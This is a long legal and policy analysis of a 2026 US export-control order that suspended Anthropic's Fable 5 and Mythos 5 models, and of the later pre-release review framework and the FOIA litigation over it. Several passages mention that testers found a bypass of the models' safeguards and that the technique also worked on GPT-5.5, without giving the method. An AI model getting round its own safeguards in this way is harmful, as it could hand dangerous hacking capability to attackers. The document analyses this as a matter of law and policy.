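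Anthropic's own test results don't explain the withdrawal very well either. Its improved filter is an obvious reason to release Fable 5, but if CAISI rated the original safeguards as highly as Anthropic reported, it's unclear why those weren't enough. The filter also can't explain the earlier return of Mythos 5, which went to vetted users with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic's commitments fit the timing better. They mostly concern how the company would work with the government, which suggests that officials wanted a more cooperative supplier at least as much as a better filter. This is an inference, and a secret assessment might contradict it.

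### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, while both models were still offline, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked what the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk was, which technical evaluations supported it and who had carried them out. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and, if the department had evaluated all of them against the same standard, what the results were.

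The members also asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology. They asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether officials gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria would end the restriction and who would make that decision. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to discuss classified matters privately.

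It's unclear whether Lutnick replied. On 3 August five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) were still asking the administration many of the same questions, including what its standards were, what notice it would give companies and what opportunity they would have to rebut its evidence. They also asked how it would distinguish an isolated bypass from an unacceptable capability. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and said one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order. They didn't name the laboratory or show that the order had caused the rise.

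Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve is-informed letters. That is BIS's usual practice for such letters, but it doesn't answer the House members' question about section 4817, which has its own interagency process.

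Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's warning. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

This is hard to reconcile with the timetable. If CAISI had found an unacceptable risk before 9 June, it's odd that officials let the launch go ahead. If it assessed the risk after hearing from Amazon, it had about a day to do so. CAISI already had an arrangement to test Anthropic's models before release, so it could have updated earlier work quickly. But Kessler gave no date, method or result for the evaluation.

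Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary path in the June executive order.

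## The legal arguments for and against the June order

No court ruled on the June order. On an ordinary reading, the export rules authorized a much narrower order than the one the Commerce Department issued, and the department's procedure was poor even for an emergency. But a company has few ways to challenge an export control in court, and the government would probably have won a dispute over the department's authority.

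### The government's case on authority

ECRA supports the government's case in several ways. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) defines an export to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner", and the word "includes" suggests the definition isn't exhaustive. One purpose of the controls is to keep items from people who would disrupt critical infrastructure, which is what officials feared from a hacking model. ECRA also expressly lets the commerce secretary notify an individual company that it needs a licence, so the power to send is-informed letters comes from Congress as well as from BIS's regulations.

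Lutnick also cited section 4817, which covers emerging technology, and it's hard to think of a better example than Mythos 5. To invoke section 744.22, he had to find an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown, which doubted much of the order, accepted that the public record gave this finding a factual basis.

The government can also defend the order's worldwide scope, because a block on Russia alone would be easy to evade. Russian intelligence officers can log in from other countries, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, pointed out that users can easily disguise their location.

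Another argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves exports. ECRA's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Rozenshtein suggested that this arguably covers some of what a model writes. Since 2022 the EAR have controlled technology for developing "intrusion software", which is roughly software that gets past a computer's defences to steal data or take control. If Fable 5 explains to a customer in Lyon how to build such a program, Anthropic has arguably exported that technology to France, even though the model never left its server. BIS did not rule out this argument in its 2014 opinion on cloud software.

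In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless (2026) found the government's case persuasive. On this view, officials who think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous capabilities should stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later.

### How far the rules stretch

Section 744.22 covers "specific exports" that might reach military-intelligence services from a short list of countries, but the June order covered every export to every country. Mayer Brown called this unprecedented. The risk of disguised users explains only some of the breadth. As the R Street Institute noted, the order did not stop an American from passing Fable 5's answers to a foreigner, so it barely affected a spy with an American helper even though it cut off Canadian programmers.

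The licensing procedure doesn't suit a worldwide rule either. Under section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to describe everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user, and it presumes that it will refuse the licence. If Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve a law firm in Toronto, it would have had no such use or user to describe and could still have expected a refusal.

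Section 744.22 requires no public process but covers only a few countries' military-intelligence services. The government would argue that section 4817 supplies the worldwide reach, since it isn't limited to particular countries. But section 4817 appears to apply only to technology identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment, and the government has never shown that it put these models through one.

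The next problem is whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review called this "a considerable stretch", because a customer sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights, design or source code. The government would likely reply that a customer can still copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review answered that BIS doesn't treat showing a foreigner a finished software program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work out the source code from it. Distillation also takes so many queries that a limit on bulk use would address it without cutting off a customer with one question.

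Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House would hardly have needed to pass if BIS already had this power. This is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about existing law. BIS's own advisory opinions are better evidence, since businesses had relied on them for years.

The exclusion for published software offers Anthropic limited help. Harvard Law Review called it "a plausible out", but Fable 5's customers couldn't pass the model on, and Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations. The argument also conflicts with the previous one, because Anthropic would be saying both that its customers never receive the model and that it has published the model to them. Lawyers can argue in the alternative, but a judge would notice the inconsistency.

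A bigger gap in the government's case is that Lutnick didn't identify the item the technology relates to, as Mayer Brown observed. Information counts as technology only in relation to an item it helps people develop, produce or use, so nobody can tell which answers need a licence until the item is named. Intrusion software would be the obvious candidate, but the EAR exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability so that someone can fix it, which is close to how Katie Moussouris described Amazon's tests. The EAR also allow many exports of this technology to private customers in friendly countries without a licence. Naming intrusion software would therefore have supported a much narrower order.

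Congress has also barred the government from using some economic powers against "informational materials" such as publications and films. The U.S. Code extends this limit to controls under ECRA, although Harvard Law Review described it as a limit on sanctions law that the EAR lack. In October 2020, after three video creators sued, a federal judge in Pennsylvania relied on the limit to block a Commerce Department ban on TikTok. The limit has exceptions for some security controls, and working attack code is more like a tool than a publication, but most of what customers got from Fable 5 had nothing to do with attacks.

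A more general objection, from Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025), is that a licensing scheme for AI models would need new legislation, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide questions of great economic and political importance. However, the Court has not applied this doctrine to national security or foreign policy, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in 2025.

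A narrower order would have been easier to defend. ECRA lets the president regulate what Americans do for foreign military-intelligence services. That power could justify a ban on serving Russia's GRU even if remote use isn't an export, but it would not justify a ban on serving Canada.

The three main commentaries differ less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein was the most favourable to the government, but he wrote before the letter leaked and had to guess what it covered.

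| Issue | Rozenshtein | Harvard Law Review | Mayer Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall authority | Plausible on its face | Novel and uncertain | Novel, with an unprecedented worldwide scope |
| Model weights | The cleanest fit, but they never leave Anthropic's servers | Giving staff access to them is probably a release | An earlier rule covered weights, but none covered the model itself |
| Outputs as technology | Arguably covered | A poor match for an order aimed at the models themselves | A possible narrower reading, but Lutnick named no related item |
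| Remote use as an export | Far from clear | A considerable stretch | Contrary to BIS's consistent past approach |

### Which claims a court could hear

In most disputes with an agency, a judge decides independently what the statute means and whether the agency acted reasonably. ECRA's exemption from the APA removes that review. DJI could argue that the Pentagon had listed it with too little evidence and a poor explanation, and in August 2026 *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) reversed part of the ruling against it. Anthropic would have had no such claim under the APA.

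It could still have argued that the order was ultra vires, but it would have had to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Having the better reading of the statute would not have been enough. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass in football, which rarely succeeds.

Two companies challenged export controls in court and lost in 2022. One ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and the Commerce Department had restricted American exports to it after concluding that it used forced labour. The company denied this and argued that the department had broken both ECRA and its own regulations. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the restriction in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The other company, FedEx, objected to being held liable for unknowingly helping customers break export rules.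 According to Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), the court relied partly on deference to the executive on national security.

Most of the objections to the June order would probably fail this test. The published-software exclusion and the country limits in section 744.22 are in BIS's regulations rather than the statute, and ECRA doesn't clearly exclude remote use from its definition of an export. The best claim is that section 4817 requires a public process before the department can control a technology, but the government could reply that Congress allowed interim controls because the full process takes too long. The limit on informational materials is a clear prohibition, but it's unclear whether it covers an AI model.

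Anthropic could still have sued on constitutional grounds, such as due process, unequal treatment or free speech. Under *Ralls*, Congress has to be very explicit before a court will conclude that it meant to exclude constitutional claims, and the U.S. Code exempts export controls only from listed sections of the APA.

### Weighing Anthropic's claim to a hearing

Anthropic would first have had to show that the government took away something the Constitution protects. It owned its models and had contracts with its customers, much as Ralls owned its wind farms. The government would have answered that Anthropic still owned the models and could still sell access to Americans in the United States. It could also have cited a 1904 Supreme Court case about imported tea, which held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

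That argument is serious for customers abroad, but weaker for foreigners living in the United States and for Anthropic's own staff. Its strength is somewhere in between for the loss of American customers, because the order didn't require that loss but made it hard to avoid.

The private interest, the first *Mathews* factor, was large, but the harm to it was temporary. Anthropic lost sales of its two newest models for up to 18 days, soon after launch, and normally couldn't have recovered that revenue from the government. Its older models stayed on sale, so the business as a whole was never at risk. A judge might also give less weight to a rich company's lost sales than to George Eldridge's disability benefits.

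The second factor, the risk of error, favours Anthropic most. The bypass evidence came from another company, and specialists disagreed about what it meant. A short exchange of documents would have reduced the risk of error, because Anthropic had a relevant comparison with other models ready the same day. The reason Lutnick actually gave was the risk from foreign military intelligence, and Anthropic had no facts about that risk to respond to.

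The third factor is the government's interest, and preventing attacks on hospitals or banks is among the most important interests a government can have. But the extra procedure Anthropic needed would have taken officials little effort. By their own account, they had spent hours that morning pressing the company to withdraw Fable 5, and they could have put their concerns in writing.

How these factors balance depends on numbers that nobody published. Suppose each day of public access to Fable 5 added a 0.1% chance of an attack costing $10 billion. Delaying the order by a day would then cost $10 million on average. If a mistaken shutdown would cost Anthropic and its customers $90 million, and a one-day hearing had a one-in-four chance of preventing one, the hearing would save $22.5 million on average and be worth the delay. If the added daily risk were 0.3%, the delay would cost $30 million,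 and the government should act before holding a hearing. The most important number is how much danger the model added to what attackers could already do, which a comparison test helps to estimate.

### Urgency, talks and secrecy

Notice sometimes defeats the purpose of an order, since someone who hears that the Treasury is about to freeze a bank account can empty it. But Anthropic could not have used a day's warning to make Fable 5 more dangerous, so the only harm from notice would have been another day of access. The government's best reply is that officials asked for a voluntary pause and Anthropic refused. If that's right, a judge would probably have allowed the order before a full hearing.

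The order's open-ended duration is harder to justify. According to News Times, it applied "until further notice", with no date for a hearing or a review. In *Barry v. Barchi*, the Supreme Court held New York's procedure unconstitutional because it set no deadline for a hearing after the suspension.

The government could point to the "intense, daily talks" that Semafor reported between officials and Anthropic. These talks partly served the purpose of a hearing, because Anthropic was soon talking to people who could change the decision. Anthropic also knew more than Ralls had, since officials had told it by phone about the bypass.

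But the talks didn't give Anthropic the opposing evidence in writing or a neutral decision-maker. They were also a negotiation, in which each side had things to trade. In a hearing, a company wins by showing that the government is wrong about the facts, but Anthropic got its models back after promising cooperation on future models. Those promises don't show whether Fable 5 was dangerous in June. *Ralls* suggests that meetings are not enough when a company doesn't know the case against it, and Anthropic apparently didn't know the government's case on the military-intelligence risk.

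The government might have argued that Anthropic could apply for a licence. ECRA requires the department to be open with applicants about its reasons for denying a licence, so an application could have produced the explanation missing from the letter. But Congress expected licensing decisions to take about 30 days, and the order lasted only 18.

Secrecy was a weak reason for officials to say so little about the bypass, since Anthropic believed it had already read Amazon's report. An unclassified summary could have stated what the testers asked, how often they succeeded and why officials thought the result mattered. The intelligence about foreign spies may have been more sensitive, but a sentence such as "a company linked to a foreign military used Mythos in May" would have given Anthropic something to check without identifying a source.

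Officials could also have shown the secret material to people with security clearances. The U.S. Code allows the president to set up a system for sharing classified information with companies to help them comply with export controls, and to give clearances to the people responsible for compliance. Anthropic had already received a top-secret facility clearance for its Pentagon work.

### Customers and users abroad

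Customers had a weaker due-process claim than Anthropic, because the government acted against their supplier. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing when the government wanted to withdraw their home's certification for public funding, even though many would have had to move. The Court reasoned that the government was regulating the home and affected the residents only indirectly. Software customers have less at stake than patients who may lose their home, so they will struggle to claim a right to a hearing. A contract promising access to Fable 5 helps a customer mainly in a claim against Anthropic.

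Foreigners outside the United States have almost no constitutional claim, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad don't have rights under the Constitution. Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States were in a better position, and their loss was more direct because Lutnick's letter explicitly covered them. But they kept their jobs and pay, so they would have had to show that losing access to a work tool deprived them of something the Constitution protects.

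### Pretext and selective treatment

Some people suspected that the stated reason wasn't the real one. The leading case on this issue is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting-rights law. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court found that he could reasonably have chosen to ask the question, but rejected the decision because the explanation seemed "contrived".

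The June order is similar. Officials complained to Anthropic about a bypass, Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and the dispute ended with promises of cooperation. Rozenshtein reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order as further proof that he had been right to cut the company off.

But the census case rested on the APA's requirement that agencies explain themselves, which doesn't apply to the June order. The ruling also doesn't forbid an official from having unstated motives alongside a real stated one. Amazon's warning was real, and it came from a company with billions invested in Anthropic. Hegseth's satisfaction is weak evidence of why Lutnick acted. A claim that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements would survive the APA exemption, but the D.C. Circuit had rejected a similar claim about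 the Pentagon's designation, even though the evidence of hostility was much stronger in that case.

More public evidence supports the complaint about selective treatment. The R Street Institute argued that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. The Cato Institute argued that the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike, which would have meant sending letters to other laboratories. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government's reason for singling out Anthropic was unclear, and that the department could end the speculation by publicly explaining the threat.

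Whether the cases were alike depends on what the government was trying to control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between restricting a model because it has a dangerous capability and restricting it only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do. If the concern was hacking ability itself, Mythos 5 was ahead of GPT-5.5, and treating it differently made sense. If the concern was what the bypass added, the published evidence suggests that GPT-5.5 posed much the same problem. The government never explained which approach it was taking.

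In court this ambiguity would have helped the government. It can defeat a claim that it singled out a company without any rational basis by pointing to almost any sensible distinction, such as the company's model being better at hacking. OpenAI also limited the release of its next model at the government's request on 26 June, which makes it harder to argue that officials cared only about Anthropic. However, that request did not carry the criminal penalties that backed the order to Anthropic.

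### Is access to a model free speech?

Anthropic sells its model's answers rather than publishing code, so the encryption cases brought by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger help it only a little. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think it probably also protects text that people create with a model, but doesn't give the model itself speech rights. Judges haven't settled these questions. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida said in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI that she wasn't yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

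If the answers are speech, the June order resembles a prior restraint, because Anthropic needed permission before providing them. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set three conditions for systems that require advance permission. The censor has to decide quickly, a court has to review the decision promptly, and the censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. The June order would fail all three, because it set no deadline, offered no special route to a court, and required the applicant to overcome a presumption of refusal. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of an approval system for AI models, but they mean one that Congress has authorised and that has proper procedures.

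The government would reply that it was restricting what the model does rather than speech. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2001, when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The argument is much stronger for attack code than for a lawyer's draft contract, and the June order stopped both. Still, the order might survive despite its breadth. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that threatened an entire app, because the government was worried about data collection rather than any particular video.

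The speech claim is uncertain, but its big advantage over the others is that, if a court accepted it, the government would have to justify the restriction with evidence. The government would then find it much harder to defend the order by saying only that the risk was unacceptable.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the legal software company with programmers in Canada, raised some of these arguments when it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It said it would also seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex, the company claimed that the order went beyond what ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions law, allow.

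The APA claim had little chance because of the exemption. The sanctions claim was relevant even though Lutnick hadn't cited the sanctions law, because that law's protection for informational materials also limits ECRA. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualified as informational materials. Legion's claim that remote access isn't an export was persuasive as a reading of the rules, but a judge would have had to find the violation clear enough for ultra vires review.

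To get an injunction, Legion also had to show harm that money couldn't repair. According to The Next Web, it told the court that its harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and that it couldn't regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. The claim of irreparable harm is more plausible than the claim of existential harm, because Legion probably couldn't have recovered damages from the government, while Anthropic's other models were still available, which makes an existential threat hard to believe. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the complaint also said BIS gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, but Legion hadn't taken part in the calls between BIS and Anthropic.

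Anthropic did not join the case. When The Next Web asked for comment, the company repeated that it was grateful for the administration's partnership in resolving the matter. Anthropic had the best claims and the most evidence, but it was negotiating with officials who could let it resume selling its models the next day.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The law didn't necessarily require the case to end there. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his challenge to the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because officials hadn't shown that they wouldn't put him back. Lutnick had warned that he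 might reimpose the controls. But Legion is a small company, and once it had access again it had little reason to keep paying lawyers to settle the question for others.

### What a judge could have demanded about the evidence

A judge could not have made the government validate its capability claim before acting. Neither ECRA nor the EAR requires an independent test, a minimum success rate or a comparison with other models. ECRA does require the department to have a process for checking whether people can easily get an item from abroad, which makes controls less effective. But that is a general instruction to officials, and a company would find it very hard to enforce in court. Under *Ralls*, judges also don't review the finding that a security threat exists.

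A judge who accepted Anthropic's due-process claim could have ordered the department to give the company its unclassified evidence and consider a written reply. If that evidence included a test, Anthropic would have learned which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts they made and what counted as success. It could then have run the same test on GPT-5.5 and given the results to the officials making the decision. The judge could also have read any classified evidence privately and asked whether officials had ever started the section 4817 process.

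Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress the government "makes its own independent assessments" of the risks of frontier models, according to S&P Global. Disclosure would have shown whether anyone had assessed Fable 5 before 12 June. If the assessment was a single demonstration, the judge could have sent the matter back for officials to consider Anthropic's reply, but could not have ordered them to run a better test.

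## June to December 2026: release by request and an unpublished review framework

Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed a different order that invited AI companies to show officials their most advanced models before release. Joining was voluntary, but after what happened to Anthropic, it was less clear that a company could safely refuse. The government would not publish the terms.

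### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days of government access, down from the 90 that officials had considered (Mondaq).

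The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The order defines a "covered frontier model" only by its result on this test, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result qualifies. The order doesn't cover other dangers, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify only if it was also good at hacking.

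The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that this decision belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA probably understands hacking better than any civilian regulator, but it also uses these models and rarely explains its decisions to the public.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it before everyone else. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, noted that the order contains no criteria for choosing those partners.

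The order's 30-day limit applies to the period before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, not the period before public release. The order does not limit how long the model can then stay with those partners.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company couldn't sue merely because officials kept its model for 40 days or treated the voluntary framework as compulsory.

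The disclaimer was legally useful. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security on 8 June that the administration couldn't have created a compulsory permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped one. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, because such overreach "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

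### GPT-5.6 and the models after it

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the June order. The company said it had shown officials the model and its launch plans. It said that, at their request, it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI also said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

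On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. The public had waited 13 days, all of them in the trusted-partner stage, for which the order sets no time limit.

The following week CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices themselves. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate if officials approve the early customers rather than the product, but the distinction makes little practical difference to a developer that has to wait for approval.

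Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini 2026, Fortune). The government has not published a list of reviewed models, so outsiders can't easily tell which later releases went through the framework or whether officials delayed any of them. The best evidence that the practice continued is the government's acknowledgment in a lawsuit that it sent AI companies lists of approved partners as late as 17 September.

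### What is known about the framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, at the end of July. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before officials briefed companies on 4 August. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The day before, an unnamed official had told Axios that the White House wouldn't necessarily share material with the public just because it was unclassified.

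Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework doesn't apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of the leading Chinese open models. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

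This gap limits what the review can achieve, since attackers can use open models while officials hold back a closed one. A month's delay could still be useful for fixing software, but officials would have to compare the model with the best open ones to know how useful. Nobody outside the government and the participating companies can tell whether the classified test includes that comparison.

About 100 organisations have early access to models through the process, but the government has published no eligibility criteria, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy, a policy consultant, also cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI, the government's AI testing laboratory, to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI and its British counterpart did publish their findings on Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction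 had at least one exception.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unknown: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters for evidence as well as diplomacy, because Britain's AI Security Institute, which produced the best independent tests of the Mythos models, could not test a model that an American company had agreed not to share.

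Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had already argued in August that the framework was voluntary in name only. He conceded that no single step created a licensing system, but said that officials now set the standard for models, chose who got them early and influenced when everyone else did, and that companies had seen from the June order what might happen if they refused. He imagined officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He offered no evidence that this had happened, but his example shows that the excluded committee might never find out if it did.

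### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August the non-profit group Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests with four agencies for records about the framework. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought the framework's full text, its legal authority and the companies involved. The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the government had set up under the same executive order.

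After receiving no records, Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and BIS on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group stressed that it wasn't asking for the classified tests or the thresholds that determine which models are covered, only for the rules and terms around them. According to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it also asked for a preliminary injunction because each new model might pass through the review before an ordinary FOIA case ended.

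In mid-September the two sides filed a joint report narrowing the request to the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as an agreement. On 30 October ONCD nevertheless withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index ONCD supplied.

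| Withheld records | Date | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy, and the government cited a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and some presidential communications.

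The government's best claim is probably under exemption 4, for the partner lists. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that AI companies gave to ONCD. A company has an ordinary commercial interest in not telling its rivals who its biggest customers are.

The claims about the framework itself look weaker. The Exemption 1 claim conflicts with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been careless, or the government may have classified the document later, which its rules allow under tight conditions even after someone has requested it. Perhaps only parts of it are classified, such as a description of the test. The government would then normally have to release the rest, but ONCD said it couldn't reasonably separate out any of the 60 pages.

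Exemption 5 also fits poorly, because it mainly protects advice officials give before a decision. Courts have long held that an agency can't use it to withhold rules it applies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies running the framework have no executive privilege. The government's answer will depend partly on whether the seven pages are a finished policy or a draft. Officials have suggested they are a draft by describing the document as evolving.

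The records are secret, but their index shows that the partner emails began on 25 June, so officials were clearing customers more than five weeks before they had a framework for doing it. The index also describes the partners as "cleared", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government merely collaborates with developers. One of the 28 records is a Commerce Department letter that the index doesn't identify. It may be Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which let selected organisations have Mythos 5 back. If so, the government filed a binding export-control decision with supposedly voluntary arrangements.

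The government identified only one record on its legal authority, a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. This doesn't show that anyone acted unlawfully, because a really voluntary programme needs little authority. But if officials had later concluded that they could make a company wait, the index would probably list some legal analysis from June or July, and it lists none. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

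### Can a court review a request?

OpenAI received a request, not an order, from a government that had just shut down a rival's product. The Supreme Court has twice considered cases in which officials got what they wanted through requests.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to a book distributor listing publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but it thanked the distributor in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the list. He stopped selling the books and returned his unsold copies, and four publishers sued. The state argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Court disagreed because people don't lightly ignore veiled threats from public officials. It found the system unconstitutional,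 since the system had no clear standard, no hearing for the publishers and no prompt review by a judge.

The second case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), concerned Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that, after a school shooting, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated insurance violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official can criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but can't use regulatory threats to suppress its speech. The Court found it useful to consider the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences.

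In the case of GPT-5.6, the tone of the request is unknown because nobody has published it. The government's power was obvious, since Fable 5 was still offline on the day OpenAI announced its limited release. OpenAI clearly didn't want the delay, but that doesn't prove it was afraid, and it has never said publicly that officials threatened it. The answer to the fourth question became worse for the government in July, when the head of BIS told Congress, as a reminder to companies, that the bureau could limit their models. That testimony would be much more useful to a court in a case about a later model than in one about GPT-5.6.

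On this evidence, the request looks more like pressure than persuasion. Pressure alone isn't enough to win a First Amendment claim, because both precedents protect speech. Rhode Island's commission objected to what books contained, and Vullo allegedly wanted to punish a group for its advocacy. Here, officials apparently delayed GPT-5.6 because of its hacking ability, and judges have not settled whether access to a model is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that a licensing system for model weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not the weights count as speech. This is sensible advice for Congress, but a judge can't impose those protections on a programme that doesn't restrict speech.

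Without a speech claim, the legality of a request depends largely on whether the government could lawfully have carried out the threat behind it. Regulators often bargain this way. A health inspector can offer to hold off closing a restaurant if the owner fixes the kitchen, and few would call this unconstitutional, because the inspector has the authority to close it. If the Commerce Department could lawfully have restricted GPT-5.6, asking OpenAI to wait was arguably the gentler choice. If it couldn't, officials obtained the delay by relying on a power they didn't have. The unresolved dispute over the June order's legality therefore also affects every request since.

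A developer might do better under ordinary administrative law. ECRA's exemption from the APA covers only what officials do under ECRA, and a request made under the executive order may fall outside that exemption. But the APA generally allows courts to review only a final agency action with legal consequences, and the government would say that a request has none. The government would find that harder to argue if it also relied on ECRA for the threat behind the request. The developer could press officials to say whether the request was voluntary, leaving the developer free to ignore it, or an exercise of export-control power, which they would have to defend as lawful. Even a statement in court that the request was voluntary would help the developer.

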